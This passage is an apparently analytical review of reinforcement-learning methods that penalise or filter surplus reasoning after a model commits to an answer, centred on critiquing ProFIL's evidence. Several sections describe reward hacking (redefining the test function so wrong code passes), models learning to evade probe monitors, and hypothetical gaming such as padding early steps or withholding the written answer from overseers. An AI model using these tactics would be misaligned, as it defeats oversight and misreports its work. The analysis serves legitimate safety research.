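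Li, Li and colleagues trained the same two distilled models as Zhen and colleagues, with 16 rollouts per problem. Over five maths test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 64.2% accuracy at 8,283 tokens to 66.8% at 4,072. They ran the ablations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Length penalty on the whole rollout's reward | 48.6% | 4,251 |
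| Progress scores without a length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Length penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Full SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Most of the accuracy gain appeared without any length penalty. Penalising the least useful steps used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading the penalty evenly, without lowering average accuracy. The version without a length penalty resembles rewarding each verified advance, one of the remedies Zhai and colleagues propose for idle text. Its responses were 64% longer than full SWAP's, so rewarding progress probably isn't enough without some penalty for length.

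Raising the penalty weight from 0.3 to above about 0.4 sharply reduced accuracy on the two AIME sets, which suggests that the penalty had begun to remove steps the model needed.

### Rewarding answers by where the reasoning stops

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) uses forced answering during training. The model writes one full chain of thought. The program then cuts the chain at random points (eight per problem in the paper's runs), adds "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering" at each cut, and has the model answer. The answers from the cuts and the full chain make up the group.

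A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. A correct one gets 1/2^(N−1), where N is its position among the correct answers, counted from the earliest cut. The first correct answer gets 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4. The first gets the full reward even if its cut comes very late in the chain. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation.

Suppose the program cuts the ten-step rollout after steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, and answers are correct from step 6 onwards:

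| Answer after step | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | +0.65 |
| 8 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| 10 (full chain) | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The full chain gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. The five responses share their opening steps, so the net effect on a step is the sum of the advantages of every response that contains it. Steps 5 and 6 get +0.70 in total, steps 7 and 8 get +0.05, and steps 9 and 10 get −0.10. Steps 1 and 2 appear in all five responses and get zero. The published objective also divides each response's contribution by its length, which gives the short wrong answers more weight per token and pushes the total for steps 1 and 2 slightly below zero.

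Dai and colleagues trained four models with S-GRPO and tested them on four maths sets and GPQA-Diamond. The 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1%, while its average response length fell from 9,147 tokens to 3,556. Plain GRPO reached 76.0% at 9,248 tokens, so nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from ordinary training, and the shortening comes from S-GRPO. Across the four models, average length fell by 40% to 61%. The abstract gives 35.4% as the smallest reduction, but that figure is for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose average length fell by 43%, from 5,727 tokens to 3,253.

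In the ablation on Qwen3-8B, training on early answers shortened the reasoning only when earlier correct answers earned a higher reward than later ones. When every correct answer got a reward of 1, responses averaged 8,179 tokens, about the same as under plain GRPO. Halving the reward for each later correct answer brought them down to 4,922 tokens, and accuracy was 84.3% instead of 83.0%. Rewarding only the earliest correct answer brought them down to 4,390 tokens but lowered accuracy to 81.7%.

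### Evidence from reward hacking

None of these experiments compares dropping a flagged rollout with penalising it under otherwise equal conditions. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make this comparison, but for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. In their coding task, the model could redefine the function that runs the tests so that incorrect code passed. They trained Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, with ten runs per condition, and used either a probe or a second language model as a monitor.

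The comparison covered three treatments. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, a thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each flagged rollout, and screening drops flagged rollouts from the update. Screening resembles ProFIL, except that it also leaves those rollouts out of the group's mean and standard deviation.

Low-weight penalties failed to prevent hacking. Stronger ones suppressed more of it but also encouraged the model to evade the probe. The model first used text that the probe scored wrongly, and later its activations shifted so that the same text got a lower score. When a progressive penalty had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs ended up writing only incorrect responses. Screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in activations, although models still learned hacks whose text the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit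 when the monitor was a language model.

The probes here read the activations of the model being trained, so the results support Parekh's concern about that setup and the choice to probe a frozen copy instead. They also give a reason to prefer a mask to a penalty when a probe does the flagging. The results on effectiveness may transfer less well because the incentives differ. A hack that the monitor misses earns a large reward, so a weak intervention has to work against a strong incentive. Surplus text after commitment earns nothing extra from the verifier, so withholding credit might be enough to reduce it.

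### Faithfulness or length

Parekh's stated aim is reasoning that matches the model's actual progress. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also aims at faithfulness, but it studies small models and uses a factual check. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If it is correct, each sentence of the reasoning gets +1 or −1 from the check. Sentences also lose reward for repetition and, if they pass the check, for adding little information. A false step in a successful rollout can therefore get a negative reward, which a rule based only on the commitment point would not ensure.

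The methods of Zhen, Tan, Chang, Dai, Li and their colleagues all aim to shorten responses with little or no loss of accuracy. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) comes closer to faithfulness, because it shifts a rollout's advantage towards steps that provide information used in later reasoning, but its goal, too, is to save tokens. Zhen and colleagues write of preserving "reasoning fidelity", but the evidence they give is accuracy.

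These studies mostly address faithfulness in the temporal sense. In Zhen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, text after the first correct answer fell from 51.6% of the response to 6.1% on MATH-500. But the reward used the same measure, and a model could lower it by doing all its checking before it writes the answer down. Forced answering on the trained models would reveal this, but Zhen and colleagues don't report it. Li, Li and colleagues found that, after training, more steps raised the probability of the correct answer, but they also measured this with the quantity that the training rewarded.

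There is almost no work on the logical and causal senses. S-GRPO gives the largest reward to the earliest correct answer, even if the text before the cut doesn't support it, so a lucky guess after step 2 would earn more than a complete derivation at step 6. None of the papers on length methods reports a test that alters the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

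## What the filtering experiment found

Parekh compared ProFIL with ordinary GRPO on four tasks. The clearest change was on LiveCodeBench, where the number of chains with a very high post-commitment score fell from 35 to 10 out of 131. The changes on the other three tasks were small. The score comes from the same probe that the filter used during training, so the result needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on it.

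### The design

The base models are the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models, which DeepSeek trained to imitate the responses of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For each task, one copy was trained with plain GRPO and another with ProFIL, using the same settings apart from the filter. Training lasted 256 update steps on MMLU-Redux and three passes over the problems on the other tasks.

The comparison is therefore fairly clean, but it has only one run per condition. Parekh's confidence intervals reflect the limited number of test questions and don't measure how much the results would change if the same training were repeated with different random rollouts.

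### How many chains changed

The headline measure is the share of chains with a probe score above 0.9. It is not the measured share of post-commitment steps, which would require forced answering on the finished models' chains. On three of the tasks, the shares correspond to these counts:

| Task | Test problems | Plain GRPO | ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 3 chains (0.6%) | 0 chains |
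| LiveCodeBench | 131 | 35 chains (26.7%) | 10 chains (7.6%) |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 8 chains (1.6%) | 4 chains (0.8%) |
| ToolUse | 68 | 0.527 | 0.468 |

Parekh's abstract gives the reduction as 11% to 100%. The 100% is the GSM8K result, which comes from three chains. If the two GSM8K models had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The corresponding probability is about 40% for MMLU-Redux and well under 0.1% for LiveCodeBench, so the LiveCodeBench difference is very unlikely to come from the choice of test problems.

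If the evaluation averages the step scores as training does, a chain counts at the 0.9 threshold only when almost all of its steps are surplus. The GSM8K chain with six surplus steps out of 11 would not count, because a perfect probe would give it only 0.55. The low counts on GSM8K and MMLU-Redux therefore don't show that the plain models rarely wrote surplus text.

The 11% is the ToolUse result. Its two values seem to be averages, since neither corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 68. The number of ToolUse chains with a single block of reasoning rose from 1 to 8, which is a more concrete sign of change. That count is small, but it doesn't depend on the probe.

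### The choice of cutoff

Parekh also reports the results at lower cutoffs. Here they are for LiveCodeBench, as counts out of 131, including a comparison model that Parekh trained with a length penalty:

| Cutoff | Plain GRPO | Length penalty | ProFIL | Fall from plain GRPO to ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | 85 | 53 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 59 | 79 | 47 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 55 | 72 | 35 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 43 | 60 | 17 | 60% |
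| 0.90 | 35 | 49 | 10 | 71% |

(The rounded rates give 72% in the last row.) ProFIL has the lowest count at every cutoff, but the size of its advantage depends on the cutoff. It has 25 fewer chains than plain GRPO above 0.9 but only 11 fewer above 0.05, because it has more chains between those two scores (43, against 29 for GRPO). Much of the improvement is therefore a shift from very high scores to moderate ones. Trimming part of the surplus text would have this effect, and so would rewording it in a way that lowers the probe score.

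On MMLU-Redux, the two models tie at a cutoff of 0.5, with 9 chains out of 500 each, so Parekh's statement that ProFIL scores lower at every cutoff in every domain is wrong. The same part of the paper calls 0.5 the default cutoff, although the headline results use 0.9. It also describes the values as shares of steps, but every LiveCodeBench value is a whole number of chains divided by 131.

### Accuracy

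Parekh reports that ProFIL preserves or improves accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.778 to 0.830 (389 to 415 correct answers out of 500). A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04. The two confidence intervals overlap, but requiring them not to overlap is a stricter standard than the direct test. This is modest evidence of an improvement on these questions, and another pair of training runs could easily give a different gap.

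On LiveCodeBench, the direction depends on the protocol:

| LiveCodeBench protocol | Plain GRPO | ProFIL |
|---|---|---|
| Best score during training, with sampled responses | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Final test, with greedy decoding | 0.214 | 0.183 |

In the first protocol, the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, and the reported figure is the highest of the scores logged every 20 updates. The highest of many noisy scores usually overstates performance. The final test doesn't select the highest score this way. In that test, ProFIL solved 24 problems and plain GRPO solved 28. This difference is well within chance, so the test shows neither harm nor benefit. The gain at the training peak is therefore poor evidence that the finished model improved.

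The LiveCodeBench checkpoints from Parekh's threshold simulation suggest that the result emerged late in training. The figures for update 440 match those of the finished ProFIL model, but at update 320 both accuracy and the share of chains scoring at least 0.5 were worse than in the finished plain model. If both checkpoints come from the same run, the improvement appeared within 120 updates. We can't tell from a single run how reliably it would appear again.

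Parekh also takes the preserved accuracy to confirm that the removed text had never contributed to the answers, but that doesn't follow, even where accuracy held up. Training changes how the model solves problems, so the new model may not need text that the old one used. Removing the text from the old model's chains of thought would test this more directly.

### Whether shorter chains explain the result

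ProFIL shortened the chains by 4% to 19%, depending on the task. Shorter chains could score lower just because they have less room for surplus text. If so, an ordinary length penalty would have the same effect without a probe.

The length-penalty model on LiveCodeBench is the control for this. Its chains were about 8% shorter than plain GRPO's, compared with 4% for ProFIL, yet its share of chains above 0.9 rose from 0.267 to 0.374. A length penalty applies equally to useful and surplus text, so it may have removed more of the reasoning before the commitment point than after it. The rise could also be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.06. However, the length-penalty model had 49 chains above 0.9 and ProFIL had 10, a gap much too large to be chance.

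This is good evidence that ProFIL's lower scores don't come from shortening alone. It is weaker evidence for Parekh's interpretation that ProFIL detects commitment better than a length penalty does, because ProFIL was trained against this probe's scores and the length-penalty model was not. That gives ProFIL an advantage in any comparison that uses those scores. Forced answering on both models' chains would be a fairer comparison.

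Parekh also sorted the LiveCodeBench chains by length into five equal groups and compared the models within each one. ProFIL scored lower in every group. This is further evidence against length as the explanation, although the groups are small. If the pool contains 131 chains from each of two models, a group has about 26 per model, and only ten ProFIL chains scored above 0.9 across all five groups. The comparison also relies on the probe's scores again. Prasad and colleagues tested more directly for a similar shortcut in RLFR, where a model could avoid false claims by saying less. They counted the entities in the RLFR model's answers and found almost exactly as many as in the base model's.

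### Headings that restart the solution

In one check, Parekh searched LiveCodeBench chains for headings such as "Approach", "Solution" or "Explanation", under which some chains work through the solution again. At least one of these headings appeared in 72% of the plain model's high-scoring chains. The rate was at most 3% in the other groups Parekh compared and zero after ProFIL.

The probe still determines which chains count as high-scoring, but the heading count doesn't depend on it, so the drop to zero is a real change in what the model writes. But the drop doesn't show whether the explanation disappeared along with its heading. A probe trained on the base model's chains may have learned to associate the headings with surplus text, and a model could then lower its score by writing the same explanation in ordinary paragraphs.

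The lengths give some reason to take this seriously. A chain that scores above 0.9 should be about nine tenths surplus text. If ProFIL had removed that text from 25 chains of average length, the total length would have fallen by about 17% (25/131 × 0.9). The average chain shrank by only 4%, from 12,382 characters to 11,875. High-scoring chains may have been shorter than average, and other chains may have grown, so this doesn't prove that the explanations survived. Reading a few dozen of the released chains would probably show whether they did.

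### The language-model judges

The check with the least connection to the probe uses another language model as a judge. It read each chain with a written rubric for faithfulness and saw neither the probe's scores nor the training labels. On LiveCodeBench, it rated 49% of the plain model's chains and 73% of ProFIL's as strictly faithful. The 95% confidence intervals are 39% to 59% and 64% to 81%, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of chains. (These intervals fit a sample of 100 chains per model, although Parekh describes scoring every rollout and the test set has 131 problems.)

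A judge of this kind can detect repetition or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but not whether the written steps produced the answer. Its ratings are therefore evidence about temporal and logical faithfulness, but provide little evidence about causal faithfulness. If the rubric treats surplus text as unfaithful, the judge may also be giving higher ratings for the same trimming that the probe rewards. Those ratings would confirm that the trimming is visible in the text, but they would not be separate evidence of better reasoning.

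The measured rate of faithful reasoning can depend on the classifier. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 responses from 12 open models. In each response, a hint in the prompt had led the model to change its answer, and the classifiers judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases that the search missed gave 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%.

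The choice of classifier also changed how models ranked. With the panel, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 71.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4, they scored 68.3% and 81.0%. Qwen's 27-point lead became a deficit of about 13 points, so a 24-point gap under one judge could also depend on the choice of judge. The risk is probably lower for ProFIL, because it compares two versions of the same model on the same problems. Young's classifiers also disagreed mostly about whether a model only had to mention a hint or its answer had to depend on it, and that question doesn't arise in the same form for surplus text. A second judge with a different rubric would still be useful.

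It isn't clear which judge produced Parekh's figures. The first version of the paper names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the revision names GPT-4.1 and gives identical figures. Parekh's abstract in the 2026 listing of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still names Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two different judges would be unlikely to produce identical figures. In Young's data, the panel and Claude Sonnet 4 differed by at least 2.6 points on all 12 models. It is more likely that Parekh changed the name without running a new evaluation, perhaps to correct a mistake. Until this is resolved, nobody else can repeat the evaluation and be sure they are using the same judge.

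Parekh also had a judge compare pairs of chains, one from each model. The judge preferred ProFIL's chain in 71%, 72%, 58% and 57% of comparisons on the four tasks, where no preference would give 50%. These results don't depend on the probe either, and they extend the evidence beyond LiveCodeBench. The two lower figures are hard to interpret without the number of pairs. A preference of 57% would be convincing with 500 pairs but could easily be due to chance with 68, the size of the ToolUse test set.

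### What the AUROC audit can rule out

Training against a probe can teach a model to hide a behaviour from that probe instead of giving it up. To check for this, Parekh used the frozen probe to score LiveCodeBench chains from the plain, length-penalty and ProFIL models, and compared the scores with labels from forced answering. The AUROC was 1.000 for all three models throughout training.

If the AUROC of 1.000 on LiveCodeBench is genuine and the labels are right, ProFIL did not learn to evade the probe there by phrasing some redundant checks so that the probe missed them. Forced answering would still have labeled those chains as surplus, but the probe would have scored them no higher than clean chains, and the AUROC would have been lower.

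The AUROC doesn't rule out a general drop in the scores, because it depends only on their order. If surplus chains scored 0.95 before training and 0.85 afterwards, while clean ones went from 0.3 to 0.2, the AUROC would be 1.000 both times. The headline measure, the share of chains above 0.9, would fall to zero without any surplus text disappearing. The growing number of LiveCodeBench chains with moderate scores makes this a practical concern.

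The audit also has the same weaknesses as its labels. If a model moved all its checking ahead of the first complete program, both the labels and the probe would classify the checking as necessary reasoning, and the AUROC would stay perfect.

The AUROC of 1.000 is surprising because the probe scored only 0.928 on held-out chains from the base model, where it should do best. Scoring whole chains instead of single steps would remove some of the noise. But even in the highest-scoring third of the plain model's chains, only about 33% ended with correct code. Under Parekh's definition, a chain that never yields a correct forced answer should have no surplus steps. So either many of these chains had working code and lost it, or the accuracy test is stricter than the labelling rule, or the probe gives high scores to failed chains. The last explanation would be incompatible with a perfect AUROC. If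 the labels came from the probe's own scores, the AUROC would automatically be 1.000, and the released rollouts and probe weights should allow someone to check for that.

### A new probe and related evidence

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a probe can stop working after training. The concept may have moved to a form the probe can't read, or it may be gone from the layer it reads. Training a new probe helps to tell which happened. A new linear probe can find a concept that has moved to a different direction in the activations, but a concept in a nonlinear code needs a more flexible probe.

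Their results are fairly encouraging for ProFIL's arrangement. In a reward-hacking experiment, when gradients passed through the probe's score, the hacking stopped but the original probe became much less reliable, although a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept. When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained models to be less harmful, with rewards from a fixed direction in the activations of a frozen copy of the initial model. At the same level of usefulness, this reduced harmfulness more than using probes that were updated during training, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. ProFIL uses the same kind of frozen scorer, but none of these experiments involved post-commitment text.

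Parekh also used a newly trained probe as a check. A new probe doesn't share the accidental errors of the one the policy trained against, so it gives some protection against evasion tailored to those errors. But if it learned from the same kind of forced-answer labels, it would repeat the mistakes in those labels, such as treating a late repair as surplus text, and the two probes could agree only because they had learned the same flawed definition.

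### The steering sweep

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Parekh varied the strength of such a vector and concluded that training, not steering, lowers the post-commitment score.

With no steering, the sweep starts at 0.080, but the plain GRPO model scores 0.267 in the main LiveCodeBench results. These two values should match, so the sweep may have used a different model, sample or measure. Its starting value is also close to ProFIL's 0.076, which left almost no excess for steering to remove. The sweep therefore can't show that steering would fail on the plain model. It also wouldn't be an independent check if the probe supplied the scores.

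Even a properly matched failure would support only limited conclusions, because a direction that predicts a behaviour need not control it. For example, in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to combine a few numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of about 0.98 whether the model's answers were correct, but adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did.

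### The nearest independent test

Nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of ProFIL. The closest independent test of combining a probe with a verifier is Yeung and Ramaswamy's Stanford course report. Their probe predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether the model has committed to one, and it reads the activations of the model being trained. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

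When the probe's score replaced the verifier's reward, accuracy fell by 25 points in a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning and by 22 points in one that had not. The policy had learned stylistic features that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data. When the reward was the verifier's result multiplied by the probe's score, training stayed stable, and accuracy was 2.8 points above ordinary training, though the gain was not statistically significant. ProFIL's filtered reward has the same structure, except that its factor is 0 or 1, so this result supports the decision to let the probe only withhold credit.

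Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried keeping only the four rollouts out of eight that the probe scored highest, which is closer to ProFIL's filter. The effect on behaviour was similar. The average number of answers per rollout fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which they describe as learning to commit early and get it right. However, an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer, so the selection may have gone too far in some cases. Accuracy on the first answer rose by 1.5 points, which again was not significant.

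The small model's habit of answering several times may also have made this an easy case. Before training with the probe, 84% of its rollouts contained at least two answers. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version almost never gave more than one, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not train it with the probe.

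## How a filter can reward the wrong reasoning

A verifier checks only the final answer, so a chain of thought with a mistake still gets full credit if it ends correctly. Ordinary training can tolerate this because sound reasoning usually reaches the correct answer more often. A filter changes which correct answers earn credit, and it can cancel or even reverse that advantage.

### Why ordinary training favours sound reasoning

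Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They count a chain as sound if it is logically accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that a sound chain ends in the correct answer, β the same chance for an unsound chain, and p the share of sound chains. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. With a large group and a standard deviation of σ, the expected advantages under GRPO are

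sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so the update makes sound chains more likely on average.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that α exceeds β. Wen and colleagues justify it by the logical habits that models pick up in pretraining. The assumption is plausible for a long calculation, but less so for a four-option question or a fact that the model remembers, where a bad argument barely lowers the chance of a correct answer. Their conclusion that p rises monotonically is also too strong for real training, where groups are small and an update for one prompt affects the others.

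Their experiments do support the general direction. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, giving each version up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When one correct answer among the attempts was enough, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

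### How a filter reverses the preference

Suppose a filter flags a share f_s of the sound correct rollouts and f_u of the unsound correct ones, and sets their rewards to zero. The theorem's condition then becomes

α(1 − f_s) > β(1 − f_u)

In a hypothetical example, a model produces equal numbers of sound and unsound reasoning chains. Sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The filter flags 75% of the correct rollouts with sound reasoning, 10% of the correct ones with unsound reasoning and none of the wrong ones, and flagged rollouts earn no reward. The average reward is then 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for sound reasoning and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for unsound reasoning. Unsound reasoning earns more on average, even though sound chains are three times as likely to be right.

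The table gives the average advantages before division by the standard deviation. The last column shows how many of the correct rollouts with sound reasoning the filter would have to flag, with everything else unchanged, for the update to favour unsound reasoning.

| Rule | Sound | Unsound | Reverses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +0.30 | −0.30 | – |
| Zero reward, no mask | −0.02 | +0.02 | 70% |
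| ProFIL (statistics over all rollouts) | +0.14 | +0.03 | 86% |
| Mask, statistics over kept rollouts | +0.10 | −0.10 | 96% |

ProFIL's mask keeps sound reasoning ahead in this example. The overall mean is 0.2475, so a kept correct rollout gets +0.7525 and a kept wrong one gets −0.2475. Sound chains average 0.225 × 0.7525 − 0.1 × 0.2475 = +0.14. Unsound chains have more kept correct rollouts, but 70% of unsound chains end in a wrong answer, which pulls their average down to +0.03. The two kinds compete for probability, so the gap between their averages matters, and it has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.11.

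Computing the statistics over only the kept rollouts would leave a gap of 0.20. Parekh's revised paper now says that this is not equivalent to ProFIL's rule. Either rule would give weaker protection if the filter also flagged wrong rollouts, because the mask would prevent their negative advantages from being applied.

### Whether the danger is real

A filter could easily flag sound solutions more often than ones that reach the answer by chance. A sound solution might derive the answer and then verify it at length, while one that reaches the answer by chance in its last line has no text after the commitment point for the filter to flag.

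The LiveCodeBench results give some reason to worry. The third of the plain model's rollouts with the most late elaboration was right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least. Parekh reports a rank correlation of 0.24 with a p-value of 0.016, which would fit a sample of about 100 rollouts, with roughly 11 correct answers in the top third and 3 in the bottom. Parekh calls the late text a "confidence ritual" that the model produces on problems it can already solve.

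Some of this correlation probably comes from the labels, because the probe learned from failed chains whose steps were all labelled 0. The thirds also mix different problems, whereas GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem. If easy problems attract more elaboration, the filter removes credit mostly on easy problems and needn't favour unsound reasoning on any of them. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a sound chain. The figures show that the filter is likely to affect correct rollouts most, but f_s and f_u remain unknown.

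Parekh replies that looking only at correct answers on GSM8K and MMLU-Redux leads to the same conclusion, so the improvement does not come from counting failed chains as faithful. This check addresses measurement, but it doesn't show which correct chains lost credit during training. It also leaves out LiveCodeBench, which has the strictest threshold. On the other two tasks there was little to compare, because very few of the plain models' chains scored above the headline cutoff.

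A developer could estimate f_s and f_u directly by sorting each prompt's correct rollouts into sound and unsound, with a judge like the one Wen and colleagues used, and counting how many of each the filter flags. If the filtered averages come close to crossing, the safest response is to raise the threshold so that the filter flags fewer rollouts.

### Guessing immediately

Suppose a model answers a four-option question with the sentence "It's probably B", and B is correct. The chain has one step and commits at that step, so its ratio of post-commitment steps is 0, the best possible value. Another rollout begins with the same sentence and then spends five steps working out why B is right. Its forced answer is also correct at step 1, so its ratio is 1, the worst possible value. A perfect probe's scores would average 5/6, or 0.83, over the six steps, so ProFIL would keep the guess and flag the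 rollout that worked out why B is right.

The verifier limits this problem, because random guesses are right only a quarter of the time. Suppose that working through the question raises accuracy to 60%, that half the rollouts are guesses, and that the filter flags only rollouts that work through the question and get it right. Guessing then becomes the better strategy if the filter flags more than 58% of those rollouts without a mask, or more than 73% with ProFIL's mask. The filter could flag that many on questions where the model favours the right option from the start.

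Parekh's results show no sign that the filter rewarded the wrong reasoning. MMLU-Redux, which has four options per question, is the only task where ProFIL's chains got longer, from 4,973 to 5,240 characters on average, and accuracy stayed at 62.4%. On ToolUse, where more chains had a single block of reasoning, correct answers rose from 36 to 38 out of 68.

To detect guessing, a developer could ask the model to answer without reasoning and compare its accuracy with that of its one- and two-step chains. If the two match and the short chains are becoming more common, the model is probably guessing. One remedy is to run this test once per prompt before training and turn the filter off wherever the model often succeeds without reasoning. This would lose much of the filter's benefit, though, because those prompts probably produce the most surplus text.

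### Diluting the score

ProFIL averages the probe's scores over the whole chain, so adding steps before the commitment point can offset the steps after it. Suppose a chain of 22 steps commits at step 10. A perfect probe would score the 12 later steps 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 12/22, or 0.55, and ProFIL would flag the chain at a threshold of 0.5. If the model adds three idle steps near the beginning, the average falls to 12/25, or 0.48, and the rollout keeps its reward even though it is longer and still has all 12 surplus steps.

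A lower threshold makes this much harder. At the LiveCodeBench value of 0.2, the same chain would need 39 idle steps. (The revised paper correctly describes the lower value as the more selective one.)

If the model padded its reasoning before committing to an answer, the ratio of post-commitment steps to total steps would improve, so the ratio can't reveal the problem. Raw step counts can reveal it, because the model is padding if the commitment point moves later while accuracy and the number of post-commitment steps stay about the same.

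A filter could instead count the steps that score above 0.5 and flag a rollout once the count reaches some limit, since early padding can't lower a count. Adding up the raw scores would be worse, because a hundred necessary steps that score 0.05 each have the same total as five surplus steps that score 1 each. A fixed limit would still flag too many rollouts on long problems, which may warrant longer checks, so the limit might have to vary by task.

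### Holding the answer back

The model could also work out an answer but avoid writing it down. In the earlier pen question, a chain might open with "three boxes of four, plus three in the drawer", spend five steps on whether the boxes are full and whether "the total" is plausible, and state 15 only at step 7. A reward based on where the text first states the answer would rate this chain as ideal, because no steps follow that point. Forced answering would probably produce 15 at step 1, which would give the chain the worst possible ratio.

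ProFIL lies between these two. The frozen copy can presumably add 12 and 3, so its activations may show that the answer is settled. On a harder problem, the trained policy may reach the answer early while the frozen copy doesn't. The probe would then score the text as unfinished reasoning. This would be worse for an overseer than ordinary surplus text, where the answer is at least visible before the repetition starts.

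One can check for this by running forced answering on the trained policy and measuring the distance between the first correct forced answer and the first written one. Some distance is normal, as the grid experiment with gpt-oss-20b showed, but a distance that grows during training would be a warning sign.

Developers could respond by labelling fresh rollouts with the current policy's forced answers and retraining the probe on the frozen copy's activations for those rollouts. Scores from before and after retraining would then not be comparable. The new probe would also fail if the frozen copy's activations contained no information about the policy's answer.

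### Losing useful checks

The labels depend on an answer key that the model doesn't have, so a check may be worthwhile even if it changes nothing.

Suppose the first answer is right 80% of the time. A check catches half of the wrong answers and spoils 2% of the right ones, which raises accuracy to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 88.4%. Half of the rollouts include this check and half stop at the first answer. Suppose also that the check is long enough for a perfect probe to flag the rollout whenever the first answer was right. These are the average advantages, again before scaling:

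| Behaviour | Accuracy | Plain GRPO | ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the answer | 88.4% | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Stop at the first answer | 80.0% | −0.04 | +0.35 |

Plain GRPO mildly favours checking, but ProFIL strongly favours stopping, because a checked rollout earns credit only when the first answer was wrong and the check corrected it, which happens 10% of the time. The mask prevents an outright penalty on checking, but the model still shifts towards stopping, which is less accurate.

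Defining commitment as the point where the answer becomes stable protects an answer that the model loses and regains, but it wouldn't help here. If a check confirms a right answer, the answer was already stable before the check, so the check would still count as reasoning after commitment.

Short checks are less likely to trigger the filter, because it tolerates some surplus text, though much less at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.5. A real probe might also trigger the filter less often than a perfect one would. It reads activations rather than an answer key, so if it has learned to detect confidence, it may give lower scores to checks the model makes when it is in real doubt.

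One of Parekh's LiveCodeBench examples shows how much the value of a check depends on the solution. The task is to subtract the smallest even character count in a string from the largest odd one. The plain model repeatedly considered whether the result could be negative, and its program passed all ten tests. The length-penalty model started its running maximum at zero, so its program couldn't return a negative result and passed only 30% of the tests. ProFIL's model avoided the problem by subtracting one value from the other directly, and it passed every test with less than a quarter of the plain model's text. Parekh chose this as the most striking of 14 cases, so it is weak evidence of how often a shorter chain with less checking still produces a correct answer.

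Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether training has damaged the model's checking, because it also rises when the model's first answers improve. A better test is to plant an error in a partial solution and measure how often the model finds it before and after training. If that rate falls, the filter could allow a few extra steps after the commitment point, or count a step as surplus only once the model gives its own answer a very high probability. A small allowance may help considerably, since waiting for a few more flagged sentences recovered most of the lost accuracy in Scalena and colleagues' early-stopping experiment.

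### Filtering out doubt and refusals

On maths problems, the text after the answer is mostly repetition and checking, but on other tasks it may contain something the user needs. Suppose a model calculates a medicine dose of 400 mg, which matches the answer key, and then adds that it doesn't know whether the patient has kidney disease, which might require a lower dose. The caveat counts as surplus because it comes after the commitment point.

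Refusals raise a similar problem. A model may see how to carry out a harmful request within two steps and then spend six steps deciding that it shouldn't. A probe trained to recognise a settled solution could give those six steps high scores.

Parekh acknowledges that a badly chosen target could filter out useful uncertainty or refusals, and calls the choice of target a value judgement. Parekh considers the immediate risk low because the labels come from matching forced answers to an answer key. That is reasonable for the four tasks in the paper, but Parekh also reports that the GSM8K probe worked on LiveCodeBench without retraining, which suggests that such a probe can fire on tasks far from the one it was trained on.

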